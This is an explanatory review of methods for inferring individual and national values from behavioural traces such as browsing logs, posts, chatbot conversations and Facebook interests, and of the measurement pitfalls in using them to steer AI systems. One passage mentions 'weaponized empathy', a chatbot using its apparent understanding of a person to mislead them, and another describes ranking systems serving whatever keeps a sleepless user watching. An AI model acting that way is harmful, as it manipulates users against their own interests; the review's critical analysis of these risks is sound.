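# Inferring a population's values from behavioural traces to guide AI systems

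## What does it mean to infer values from behaviour?

A behavioural trace is a record of something a person did, such as a post, a search, a purchase, a click or a rating. Websites, shops and apps usually collect these records in order to operate, rather than for research. Social scientists and companies also treat them as evidence of what individuals or whole countries value, and some developers train AI systems on them. This raises the measurement question of whether the records show what people value, and the further question of whether AI systems ought to follow the values inferred from them.

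Suppose a woman watches short videos until two in the morning several nights a week, and tells a friend that sleep matters a great deal to her. The app has an exact log of what she watches but no record of what she thinks about sleep. An analyst with only the log might conclude that she values entertainment more than rest. Her friend would conclude the opposite, partly because the friend and the analyst mean different things by "values".

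A value is a broad and fairly stable goal that a person regards as worth pursuing across situations, such as security or independence. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist who built one of the most widely used theories of values, explains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) that honesty can matter at work, in sport and in politics, whereas an attitude usually concerns one specific thing. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) defines an attitude as a positive or negative evaluation of some object, such as liking chocolate ice cream or thinking the death penalty morally objectionable. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and it may or may not reflect a value. At one in the morning, the woman prefers watching another video to switching off her phone, though her attitude to the app may be negative. She could be watching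 because she values pleasure or novelty, or merely out of habit, without any value behind it.

Preferences also have different names depending on how we learn about them. Her stated preference is what she tells her friend, and her revealed preference is what the analyst infers from her choices. Economists have developed a formal theory of revealed preference. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after informed thought, which neither the friend nor the analyst can observe directly. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences* sets a stricter standard, "idealized preferences", which people would hold with perfect information and judgment. Her remark about sleep may not express her reflective preference, because on reflection she might decide to keep those late hours as the only time she has to herself.

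Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, distinguish stated from reflective preferences because people often cannot produce the reflective kind on demand, and it shifts as their goals do. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts viewers, as they scroll, to think about what they want, and tried it on 15 people for ten days. Participants who got the prompts revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to do so on their own initiative. In the unprompted group, only about a fifth of the content in their feeds was what they wanted to see, compared with about half in the prompted group. The sample was small, but there was a large gap between what people watched and what they wanted to watch.

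### The traces

Most of the behavioural traces used to infer values are posts, likes, searches, browsing histories and purchases. A newer kind comes from users rating AI answers, by pressing a thumbs-up button or picking the better of two replies. *Entities of Interest* (Graus, 2017) divides digital traces into active ones, which people leave deliberately (a blog post, a tweet), and passive ones, which they may leave unknowingly by clicking a link, querying a search engine or visiting a site. Some acts are partly both, as when a shopper buys bread on purpose without thinking about the loyalty card that records the purchase.

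Each kind of trace can mislead in a different way. People who post choose what to show their audience. Clicks are more candid because people don't make them for an audience, but a click can also be an accident or the result of where the button was on the screen. Users rate AI answers deliberately, but they are judging a piece of text and may not be thinking about values at all.

People who leave behavioural traces mostly do not know that anyone is studying them, so unlike survey respondents, they have no interviewer to impress. But the researcher does not choose the question, as a survey designer would, which makes the traces harder to interpret. Simons and colleagues contrast hashtags, which nobody designed to measure anything, with a thermometer, whose reading everyone understands because it was built to measure temperature. A retweet can signal endorsement or dislike depending on its context.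 *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of twenty editions of a conference on social media research, adds that a link may reflect attention, affiliation or a relationship, and that a post may express distress without measuring how ill its writer is.

### The questionnaires

To check a trace, researchers usually use a questionnaire. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, describes four that measure his ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In the oldest, respondents rate 57 abstract terms, such as equality or wealth, from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance". The later ones describe a person in a sentence or two ("It is important to her to have a good time"), and respondents say how much that person is like them.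 The shortest has 21 items, and most people finish it within five minutes.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue in the same act, while opposite values, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. For this reason, researchers usually care more about a person's priorities, meaning how each value stands relative to the rest, than about any single rating. Single ratings can reveal little about how people differ, since nearly everyone will agree that, for example, family security is a good thing.

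The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is narrower. Its first version has 30 items on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they judge right and wrong (for fairness, "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others"). In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as that people should avoid disgusting acts even if nobody is harmed. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues found this version weak outside Western samples, where answers to items on the same concern often did not correlate well. They wrote a second version using data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality and proportionality.

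Researchers often check other measures against the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. Since 1981 it has gathered answers from over 450,000 people in 120 countries (Policy Institute at King's, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). The preferred method is to interview a random sample of adults at home. The seventh wave reached more than 80,000 respondents in 64 countries (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024), and an eighth began in January 2024, with plans to cover over 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). Interviewers using the seventh-wave questionnaire ask how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are to the respondent, which qualities children should learn at home, which groups the respondent would not want as neighbours, and whether men should have first claim on scarce jobs.

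Many of those last items are attitudes by the definition above, and Schwartz has long objected to using such items to measure values. He cites work by Clarke and colleagues on a four-item battery that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists". Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed the number of people in each group, and which wording produced more materialists depended on whether the economy had inflation or unemployment at the time. He also notes that someone who picks free speech as the most important national goal is presumably tolerant, but could be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. So researchers also have to infer values from questionnaire answers, although questionnaires have the advantage of being designed for that purpose.

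### From an act to a target

When someone uses traces to steer an AI system by a population's values, the full inference looks like this:

act → record → score → person's value → population's values → target for an AI system

A woman watches videos, and the app logs ninety minutes of viewing after midnight. An analyst's software converts the log into a high score for stimulation. The analyst treats the score as a fact about what the woman values, averages it with the scores of a million other users, and concludes that the public values stimulation. A developer then configures an AI system to serve a public with that value. Each step needs its own evidence, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

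The arrow from score to value is particularly hard to defend, because most acts serve several values at once. Schwartz's example is going to church, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. In his account each value contributes to an action according to its relevance to that action and its importance to the person. He states this in words, but a simple formula catches the idea:

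pull towards act *a* = Σ *r*ᵥ(*a*) × *w*ᵥ

Here *w*ᵥ is how important value *v* is to the person, *r*ᵥ(*a*) is how far the act serves that value (negative if it works against it), and the sum runs over all ten values. One observed act, such as a click, gives one equation with ten unknown weights. This assumes the analyst already knows every *r*, which also differs between people. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from answers about specific attitudes. He argues that doing so takes many questions across many areas of life, and that even then a consistent pattern may not turn up.

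One response is to collect many acts and look for the motive that connects them. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that does this from logs of a person's computer use. They start from what Kleinberg and colleagues call the inversion problem, in which systems model people's behaviour but miss the state of mind that produced it. For example, a user who juggles administrative tasks looks overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra duties, but looks like a procrastinator if her urgent work is unfinished. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system's inferences scored 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, while those of an earlier method scored −0.37 and 1.72. They regard accuracy as preserved, though the earlier method scored somewhat higher on it, as one would expect, since its plainer descriptions make weaker claims.

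*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) systematically lists the errors that can arise when researchers draw conclusions about a population from digital traces. Its total error framework adapts one that survey methodologists use for questionnaires. It separates measurement errors, where a measure doesn't capture the intended concept, from representation errors, where the people measured differ from the people the researcher wants to describe. Its running example is measuring approval of the US president from online traces.

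| Step | Measurement error | Representation error |
|---|---|---|
| Define the idea | Positive tweets may concern the president's private life and say little about his work in office | |
| Choose a platform | Length limits, trending lists and local norms change what people write | The platform's users differ from the country's voters |
| Collect traces | The keyword "Trump" also catches Melania Trump and card games, and misses "the president" | Frequent posters count for more; people who use other words drop out |
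| Clean and label | A word list misreads slang; a spam filter deletes genuine posts | Software guesses gender wrongly more often for some ethnic groups; bots slip through |
| Calculate and adjust | An average over tweets amplifies whoever tweets most | Weights based on all Twitter users do not fit those who discuss politics |

The errors on the right include selection bias, which arises because the people or acts on record differ from those left out. A bigger dataset does not remove this bias. Reweighting does not always help either, since two people of the same age and sex may differ in whatever made one of them post.

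Some studies use data that cannot be traced to individuals. Sen and colleagues discuss an attempt to estimate flu rates in the United States from views of 32 Wikipedia articles. The view counts are not linked to accounts, so researchers cannot tell whether a reader was ill or just curious, or whether ten views came from ten people or one. They can check the flu estimate against official medical reports, but the nearest equivalent for a nation's values is another questionnaire.

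The framework only estimates what a population values. Moving from that estimate to what an AI system should aim at is a moral and political step, and more accurate measurement cannot justify it.

### Reliability, validity and prediction

Reliability, construct validity and predictive accuracy are easily confused. Reliability is the consistency of a measure, either between items meant to measure the same thing or between the same person's scores on two occasions. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. Predictive accuracy is how well its scores forecast an observable outcome. Simons and colleagues treat reliability as the first check, since a researcher should establish that a score measures something before arguing about what it measures. They had a language model rate tweets for how certain, important and moral the writers' attitudes were. The ratings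 were consistent with each other, but only partly behaved as measures of those three qualities should.

Most studies in this field report their results as either a correlation or an AUROC. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square is the share of variation in one quantity that can be explained by a straight-line prediction from the other, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person who is high on a trait above a randomly chosen person who is low on it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

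Both numbers depend on the measure used for comparison. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57 for the ten values in his 21-item questionnaire, with the lowest at 0.41. By a standard result in psychometrics, an error-free measure can correlate with a noisy one at no more than the square root of the noisy one's reliability. Even a perfect trace-based measure would therefore correlate at most about 0.75 with the questionnaire's score for a value of average reliability, and 0.64 with its score for the least reliable value. Measurement error in the questionnaire may partly explain a modest correlation.

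High predictive accuracy can also mislead. The woman's viewing last week probably predicts her viewing tonight very well. If an analyst labels last week's minutes "value placed on entertainment", the forecast stays just as accurate, but that accuracy is not evidence for the label. She might be watching because she has insomnia or because a night shift has disrupted her schedule. To support the label, the analyst would have to show that viewing minutes rise with other signs of the same value (convergent validity) and do not simply track something else, such as working hours (discriminant validity).

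*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (Konca and Mehler, 2026) gives an example from education. Researchers often predict students' scores from the web pages they consult, and judge the predictions by their correlation with real scores pooled across tasks. But if some tasks are easier than others, a model can do well on this measure by identifying the task, even if it can't distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. Konca and Mehler therefore tested predictions within tasks the model had not seen. None of their twelve planned tests found a significant association between the pages students consulted and how well they did relative to each other. Researchers can make the same mistake when they pool people across countries or age groups and then read the correlation as a fact about individuals.

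Data scientists' working habits make the confusion worse. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what their models should predict, found that many of these prediction tasks were really measurement problems, and that the data scientists relied heavily on predictive performance to judge whether they had framed the problem well. The same difficulty arises with wearable devices in medicine. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) warns that a digital measure can look accurate, stable or predictive yet only weakly support a particular conclusion, and proposes judging each conclusion separately.

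### How traces reach AI systems

Ranking systems, which order the posts or videos in a feed, learn to predict engagement, meaning the actions a platform counts as use, such as clicking, replying, sharing or watching. This assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want or value, an assumption that *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes as imperfect because fast emotional reactions dominate the signals. Chatbot developers turn people's ratings of answers into a reward signal, a score used in training to make a system more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned it. Language models are also trained on posts and other public writing, so they learn to produce similar text and can absorb what its writers praised and condemned. None of these methods requires anyone to estimate what people value. A ranking system can use recorded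 behaviour directly as its training target, so if the woman was watching at two a.m. because she couldn't sleep, the system still learns to supply more of whatever kept her watching.

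## How well do posts, browsing and phone use predict one person's values?

To test whether traces reveal a person's values, researchers need a record of what people did and the same people's answers to a values questionnaire. They train software to predict the answers from the record, then check its predictions for people whose data was not used in training. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues did this with 7,633 people in the United States in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (2017).

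### Browsing and phone use

Every participant answered demographic questions, the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire and one of Schwartz's portrait questionnaires. For one month, 5,008 let the researchers log which websites they visited on a desktop computer, how often and for how long. The other 2,625 installed a phone app that logged their mobile browsing and the apps they had open. The sample resembled the country on several measures, but it had too few adults under 25 (3.4 per cent, against 13 per cent in the census) and too few Hispanic people (4.5 against 17.8 per cent).

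For each value, the team split people at the median into a high half and a low half, then trained a random forest to tell the halves apart. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts people through a series of simple questions, such as whether they visited a certain site more than a few times, and the forest pools the trees' answers. The team trained the forest on four-fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had served as the test set.

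| What the forest predicted | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Demographics | Gender 0.90, ethnicity 0.74, having children 0.72, age group 0.71, income 0.60, education 0.59 |
| Moral concerns | Purity 0.67, authority 0.66, loyalty 0.63, care 0.62, fairness 0.58 |
| Schwartz values | Universalism 0.62, tradition 0.60, hedonism 0.60, achievement 0.59, conformity 0.59, power 0.58, security 0.58, stimulation 0.58, self-direction 0.57, benevolence 0.56 |

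These are the best results from four sets of data (desktop browsing, phone browsing, phone apps, and phone browsing and apps combined), so they slightly overstate how well the method works. For benevolence, phone apps alone scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

An AUROC of 0.60 for tradition means that, given one random person from the high half and one from the low half, the forest ranks them correctly 60 times out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. Given a man and a woman, it would correctly tell which is which 90 times out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Placing one person in the correct half is harder. If the forest's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each half, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to about 57 correct placements in 100, and 0.90 to about 82. A company that labelled a million customers high or low on tradition this way would mislabel around 430,000. Some of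 those errors may cancel out in an average over many people, but they make the label nearly useless for any one customer.

Gender is an extreme comparison, though. The scores for income and education fell within the same range as those for the values, partly because they had several categories and the values had only two. When Kalimeri and colleagues reduced income and education to two categories, the scores rose to 0.70 for income and 0.63 for education. The score for telling Democrats from Republicans was 0.70. Values were therefore harder to predict than most demographic facts, though education was nearly as hard.

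### Why the scores were low

Kalimeri and colleagues offer several explanations. To protect privacy, they stored only domain names, so two people who spent the same time on Wikipedia looked identical even if one read about saints and the other about motorbikes. They also suspect that people reveal their moral concerns only in particular circumstances, which may seldom arise in a month of ordinary browsing. Personality is easier to detect. Extraverts call and meet more people, which software can count, whereas a concern for fairness can take a different form in every dispute. The researchers also expect people to express morals more in what they say than in which sites they visit.

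They hope that longer observation would also help, but their own results give only weak support for this. Among the most active desktop users, they varied how many websites the forest could use for each person. Beyond about 40 sites, extra ones made little difference for any trait. Watching people for a year might still catch rarer events, but adding more domain names alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

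Noise in the questionnaires doesn't seem to be the main reason the scores are low, though it could also contribute. The forest predicted achievement no better than tradition, even though the achievement items were the most consistent with each other (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and the tradition items were the least (0.60).

Some of the forest's best clues look like expressions of the value itself. Having a Bible app predicted high purity and high tradition-minded values, and visiting an animal rescue site predicted high care. Others are harder to interpret this way. Using Snapchat predicted low scores on conservation (Schwartz's name for the group made up of security, conformity and tradition), but it also predicted being under 25. Young people's values differ from older people's on average, so the forest may have partly detected age without detecting anything about a particular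 young person's values. Kalimeri and colleagues predicted each trait separately, so their scores don't reveal whether the forest detected individual values or only age. An analyst would have to show that the traces still predict values among people of the same age and sex.

### People's own words

If domain names contain too little information to predict a person's values, what people write should work better. *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) compared 799 Reddit users' posts with their answers to the 21-item questionnaire. The average user had written more than 20,000 words. Software counted how often each person used words from several dozen categories, such as family, work, anxiety and swearing. The questionnaire items for some of the ten values had very low internal consistency (as low as 0.27), so the researchers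 combined the ten values into five broader groups.

The study found many small associations between people's values and the words they used, most of which make sense. People who scored high on conservation swore less. People who scored high on hedonism wrote more about leisure and less about work and family. People who put the welfare of others first used "we" more often, perhaps because they give more advice. No single correlation was much above 0.18, so no category of words explained more than about 3 per cent of the variation in a value.

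When Chen and colleagues used all the categories together to separate the high half from the low half, the best classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.61. Kalimeri's team later got similar results from domain names, which makes it doubtful that the lack of text was the main problem in their study. For concern for others, the AUROC was 0.60, and the classifier recognised 67 per cent of the high scorers but only 50 per cent of the low ones. The correlations between predicted and actual values look better, at 0.35 to 0.41, but Chen's team describes only the classifiers as tested on unseen users, so the correlations may partly reflect a model fitted to the same people it was judged on. The team concluded that word use could help to rank a large group, for example to find likely volunteers, but could not accurately classify an individual.

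Both of these tests assume that the questionnaire measures values correctly. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues objected that a questionnaire can only record the values its designers thought to ask about, while someone asked openly might say "to work hard" or "be a good mother". They had 767 people complete Schwartz's 57-item survey, write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and write for another six about what they had done in the past week. Software looked for words that tended to occur together and found 16 themes in the essays on values (including religion, honesty and family) and 27 in the essays on behaviour.

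Survey scores were only weakly related to essay themes. People who wrote about religion scored higher on tradition, but many of the other themes had little connection with any Schwartz value. Survey scores were linked to 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, while essay themes were linked to 14. Boyd and colleagues concluded that people's own words predict behaviour better than a questionnaire does. They found a similar pattern in the status updates of about 130,000 Facebook users.

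However, that comparison favours the essays. The behaviours also came from the participants' writing, and someone who writes about church when asked about values is likely to mention church when asked about the week. Some of the link may therefore come from a person's habits as a writer. There were also more essay themes than survey values, which gave the essays more chances for a match, and a link counted if it explained just 1 per cent of the variation. The survey also captured more than the researchers suggest. They describe one respondent who wrote about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive, and they see no particularly strong values in that person's survey scores. But the score for power was 1.72 points below the person's own average, which clearly indicates a low priority and fits the essay rather well.

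Their objection still matters for how we read an AUROC of 0.60, because some of the shortfall may come from values people hold that the questionnaire leaves out. But a researcher who drops the questionnaire for that reason can no longer check whether a prediction is right.

### Language models

Software that counts words treats "I hate my job" and "I would hate to lose my job" as almost the same, while a language model can tell them apart and can draw on what someone said three weeks earlier. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this use of language models with 20 people who had texted a chatbot companion for a month. They had sent an average of about 159 messages each, covering about 110 topics. A language model read the chats and predicted how each person would answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire.

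The predictions agreed moderately with the real answers, but the model consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. This may be because people talk to a chatbot about their plans and decisions, and have less reason to mention the customs they follow without thinking. In interviews, participants liked seeing themselves from the outside, but complained that the model gave too much weight to whatever they happened to mention, missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes.

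By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Their conviction is poor evidence of accuracy, because people readily recognise themselves in a plausible description. Yun and colleagues warn that such conviction could also expose people to "weaponized empathy", where a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them.

The sample is too small to show how much language models have improved on word counts, and the conditions were favourable, since few people leave a month of candid conversation in one place. Asking people about their values is still much simpler. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which studies how to fit a model's answers to a user's values, used profiles of real people obtained by giving 959 Americans the 57-item questionnaire.

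### The post, the reader and the author

To predict a questionnaire score from someone's posts, the software, or a person training it, first has to decide what value a post expresses. Researchers often take that judgement for granted. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) checked it in *Whose Values?* by collecting 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts from 1,079 people.

The posts came from the X feeds of 281 Americans. After training on practice posts and passing a short test, each annotator rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on how strongly they expressed each of 19 values (a finer division of Schwartz's ten). One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Annotators all saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed a great deal about humility, with some taking the post as a reminder not to be too sure of one's judgements about strangers. Another post was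 about an American football player who publicly thanked a teacher from fourth grade. One annotator saw caring and dependability in it, while another thought the story was about the player's success.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by comparing how two people ranked the 19 values for the same post. The average correlation was only 0.20 between two people and 0.17 between a person and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

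These figures overstate the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zeros, and a small change in one rating can move a value past many others in the ranking. If two annotators each see one faint value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on the other 17 values. If neither sees any values, they agree completely, but the method cannot compute a correlation and leaves the pair out. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise using the correlations only to compare methods. On the rating scale of 0 to 6, one person's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.1 points on average, which is still sizeable given that most ratings are near the bottom of the scale.

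The researchers improved the model in two steps. They first trained GPT-4o further on the average ratings of 600 posts that people had largely agreed about, which raised its correlation with individual annotators to 0.29. This is about as good as the average opinion of eight or more other people. They then personalised the predictions using each annotator's answers to 25 extra questions, each asking how far a particular post reflected a particular value. They had chosen these questions because people in an earlier trial disagreed especially strongly on them. A second set of models combined the answers with GPT-4o's prediction to estimate how that annotator would rate a new post, which raised the correlation to 0.33.

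| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other annotators | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on average ratings | 0.29 |
| Personalised model | 0.33 |

So a model can predict what you will see in a post better than another person's reading of it can. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a language model on 4,503 posts from X, and the model's labels also came closer to the consensus than individual annotators' labels did. The advantage depended on how error was measured. For self-directed thought, for example, the model and the annotators had the same average error, 1.06 points, but the model made fewer large mistakes. Newer models may well do better, but someone would still have to choose whose reading they should reproduce, because much of the disagreement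 is between people who understood the post.

Personalising the model brings its ratings closer to a particular reader's, but doesn't show what the person who wrote the post values. The posts came from other people's feeds, and Epstein and colleagues never asked the writers about their values. Whoever posted about the footballer may care deeply about teachers, or may just run a sports account that has to post every hour. Readers may also see their own priorities in what they read. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly annotators held the value predicted how strongly they saw it in posts.

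This is a problem for any study that profiles people from what they write. In a 2023 study, van der Meer and colleagues trained a model to label values in Reddit posts and applied it to 11.4 million comments by 19,000 users. Users with dissimilar profiles tended to disagree more, so the profiles capture something, but it could be the users' values, the topics they write about, or the communities where they write.

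### One person, several audiences

Even if we could infer values perfectly from someone's messages, the result would depend on who the messages were for. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied this in *Value Faces* with 18 people who supplied 79 chat logs, each from one relationship or group. They call the values a person expresses in a particular relationship "demonstrated values", and don't assume that any one relationship shows the real person.

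Their software divided the messages into conversations, starting a new one after each two-hour gap. For each conversation, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how far the participant showed each of Schwartz's ten values, or recorded that there was no evidence. The researchers averaged the ratings from 70 per cent of the conversations to produce a profile for each relationship. The software then guessed which relationship each remaining conversation came from, using only the value ratings.

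It was right 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent for guessing, and it beat chance for 16 of the 18 people. People's expressed values therefore changed with their company, but usually not enough to identify the relationship from one conversation. Before seeing any results, participants had also said in which relationships they thought they showed more of a value. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the software about the direction of the difference 71 per cent of the time. Koo and colleagues asked only about the largest differences the software had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones may be lower.

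One student had uploaded chats from two group projects. He scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led than in the other one. An analyst with only the first log would have called him domineering. Another participant scored high on achievement in a chat group about finishing video games as fast as possible, where there was little else to talk about. A third said he valued achievement far more than his chats showed.

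People can still have stable values. When the people around them change, a value can become more or less relevant to what they do while remaining just as important to them. The student may care about power equally in both projects, though only one put him in charge. But an analyst who sees only the messages cannot easily tell relevance from importance, and will tend to mistake the demands of a job or family for the person's own priorities.

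Much of a relationship also happens outside the log. One man texted his friends but phoned his father about anything that mattered. In another chat, the software processed threatening and religious language that came from joke photographs and a shared reference to *The Exorcist*. Participants also chose which logs to supply, and some people in the pilot sessions admitted withholding the most sensitive ones, which may show their values most clearly.

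One participant thought the values that stayed the same across her relationships described her, while those that varied most described how she treats different people. A researcher could test this idea by checking whether the constant values match a person's questionnaire answers better than a profile from any single log does. This would require logs from most of the person's relationships. An employer that has only the office chat, or a platform that has only public posts, lacks those logs.

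## What do pooled likes, searches and purchases say about whole populations?

A classifier that mislabels 43 people in 100 could still be useful for studying a country, because some of its mistakes cancel out. The national total is correct if the number of traditional people it labels untraditional equals the number of untraditional people it labels traditional. Researchers who pool likes, searches or purchases from millions of people often rely on this cancellation. But these numbers are rarely equal, and when they differ, the total is wrong no matter how many people it covers.

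### What averaging can fix

Suppose that 70 per cent of the adults in a country value tradition highly, and that a classifier labels each adult as traditional or not from their behavioural traces. It correctly labels 60 per cent of those who hold the value (sensitivity 0.60) and 60 per cent of those who don't (specificity 0.60). Out of every 100 adults, it correctly labels 42 of the 70 traditional ones and wrongly labels 12 of the other 30 as traditional. The resulting estimate is that 54 per cent of adults value tradition highly.

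An analyst who knows both rates can correct the figure:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.14 / 0.20, which is 70 per cent.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people in another country also value tradition, but they express it more at village festivals than online, so the classifier's sensitivity there is only 0.55. It labels 50.5 per cent of people as valuing tradition. If the analyst applies the correction from the first country, the estimate becomes 52.5 per cent. The second country then looks far less traditional than the first, although the same share of people value tradition in both.

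The gap is so large because dividing by 0.20 multiplies every error by five, so a shortfall of 3.5 points in the reported share becomes 17.5 points in the corrected one. Random sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so with a million people it hardly matters even when multiplied by five, but the 17.5-point shortfall would remain however large the sample.

The analyst could measure the classifier's sensitivity in the second country by surveying some people there. To estimate it to within about one percentage point, she would need around 2,400 people who hold the value, and a one-point error would still move the corrected share by four or five points. A survey of 2,400 randomly chosen people would estimate the share directly to within about one point, so she may as well use the survey for a single national figure. Pooled traces are more useful for counties or single weeks, which surveys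 seldom cover well, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same across places and weeks.

### Sixty thousand interests

*Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans* (Obradovich, Özak and colleagues, 2022) used Facebook data to compare whole countries. Facebook lets advertisers look up how many users in a place have a particular interest, such as running or a certain band. The researchers collected these figures through the company's marketing API, which lets software request them automatically. The data cover nearly 60,000 interests in 225 countries and territories, and about two billion users.

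For each country, they listed the share of users who had each interest. They then measured how far apart two countries' lists were, using the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the shares of users in the two countries who have interest *i*. Suppose there are only three interests: football, religion and cooking. In one country the shares are 60, 30 and 20 per cent, and in another they are 30, 60 and 20. The distance between them is 1 − 0.40/0.49, or about 0.18. A third country with shares of 30, 15 and 10 per cent would be at distance zero from the first, because the formula compares only the relative sizes of the shares. This is helpful if Facebook has less data about people in some countries. The formula also gives religion no more weight than an equally popular mobile game.

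Most of the results look sensible. The United States came out next to Canada, and Germany next to Austria. Almost every European region examined was closer to other regions of its own country than to regions abroad. The two exceptions were Flanders in Belgium and County Donegal in Ireland, both near borders that moved in the past two centuries. German regions split roughly along the old east-west border.

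To check the Facebook distances numerically, Obradovich's team calculated distances from World Values Survey answers for 69 countries that appear in both datasets. Across the 2,346 pairs of countries, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.54. The Facebook distances had only small positive correlations with differences in language, religion, geography and genetics.

The team also trained software to predict nearly 50 national traits from the Facebook interests. According to their summary for VoxEU, a website where economists describe their research, these traits included generosity, a preference for sons, beef consumption and contraceptive use. The average correlation between the predicted and actual traits was 0.6.

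### Extra culture or error?

A correlation of 0.54 means that the survey distances account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the Facebook distances. Obradovich and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining variation reflects aspects of culture that the survey doesn't cover. Food and sport, for example, feature heavily among Facebook interests but not in the World Values Survey.

Their main evidence comes from principal component analysis, which summarises many overlapping variables as a smaller number of separate patterns. They needed 29 patterns to account for 80 per cent of the differences between countries in Facebook interests, but only 11 for the survey answers. They call this "suggestive evidence" that Facebook covers more dimensions of culture.

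However, errors also create extra patterns. With 69 countries there can be at most 68 patterns. If all 60,000 interests were random numbers, the variation would spread almost evenly across the 68, and it would take about 54 of them to account for 80 per cent of it, more than for either Facebook or the survey. So the 29 patterns could come from a richer measure, a noisier one, or both.

The 0.6 correlation is better evidence, because it connects the interests to facts that don't come from Facebook. But software with 60,000 predictors and so few countries can fit almost any trait perfectly, so the result is only meaningful for countries left out of training. Even then, the software could predict Austria's generosity from its resemblance to Germany, without having learned which interests go with generosity. A harder test would be to leave out a whole region, such as Latin America, during training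 and then check the predictions for its countries.

Other tests could help separate culture from error. Researchers could split the interests into two random halves and calculate distances from each. If the halves disagreed, much of the unexplained part would be noise. If they agreed, researchers could then test whether the Facebook distances predict something that the survey distances do not, such as migration or the answers to a different survey. They would also have to rule out non-cultural explanations, such as differences in income or in the phones people own.

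Even if the unexplained part is culture, it may not be about values. Obradovich and colleagues define culture as what people pass on socially rather than genetically, and their examples include video games and socks. Enthusiasm for a football team is culture in this sense, but it isn't a value. The researchers also acknowledge that if people in some place spend a lot of time on religious websites, the data cannot show how important religion is to them personally. They say their measure "emphatically cannot substitute" for traditional approaches.

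### An advertising system as a measuring instrument

Facebook developed its list of interests to sell advertising. *Studying Migrant Assimilation Through Facebook Interests* (2018) explains that an algorithm assigns the interests using likes, the pages people visit and other signals. Obradovich and colleagues also list app downloads, location and behaviour on other websites that show Facebook's adverts. Researchers who use the API see only the resulting counts, so they may be unable to tell a click made out of curiosity from a lifelong devotion. Some interests come from what users choose to display. *Rock, Rap, or Reggaeton* (2019), which used musical interests to study Mexican immigrants in the United States, warns that these may be more of an identity "performance" than a true preference.

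Facebook's assignment of interests to people can be crude. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook* (2020) tried to infer people's musical tastes from those interests. It could extract only seven genres, and Facebook had linked 7 per cent of the participants to none of them and 5 per cent to all of them. The categories also suited the United States better than countries with different tastes. Obradovich's study has the same weakness, since Facebook decides which interests exist and excludes subjects it bans, such as sex. If a country's favourite pastime isn't on the list, the formula leaves it out when comparing that country with others.

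*Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (2022) notes that Facebook's API reported any count below 20 as 20 to protect users' privacy. This rounding up makes rare interests in a small population look more common than they are.

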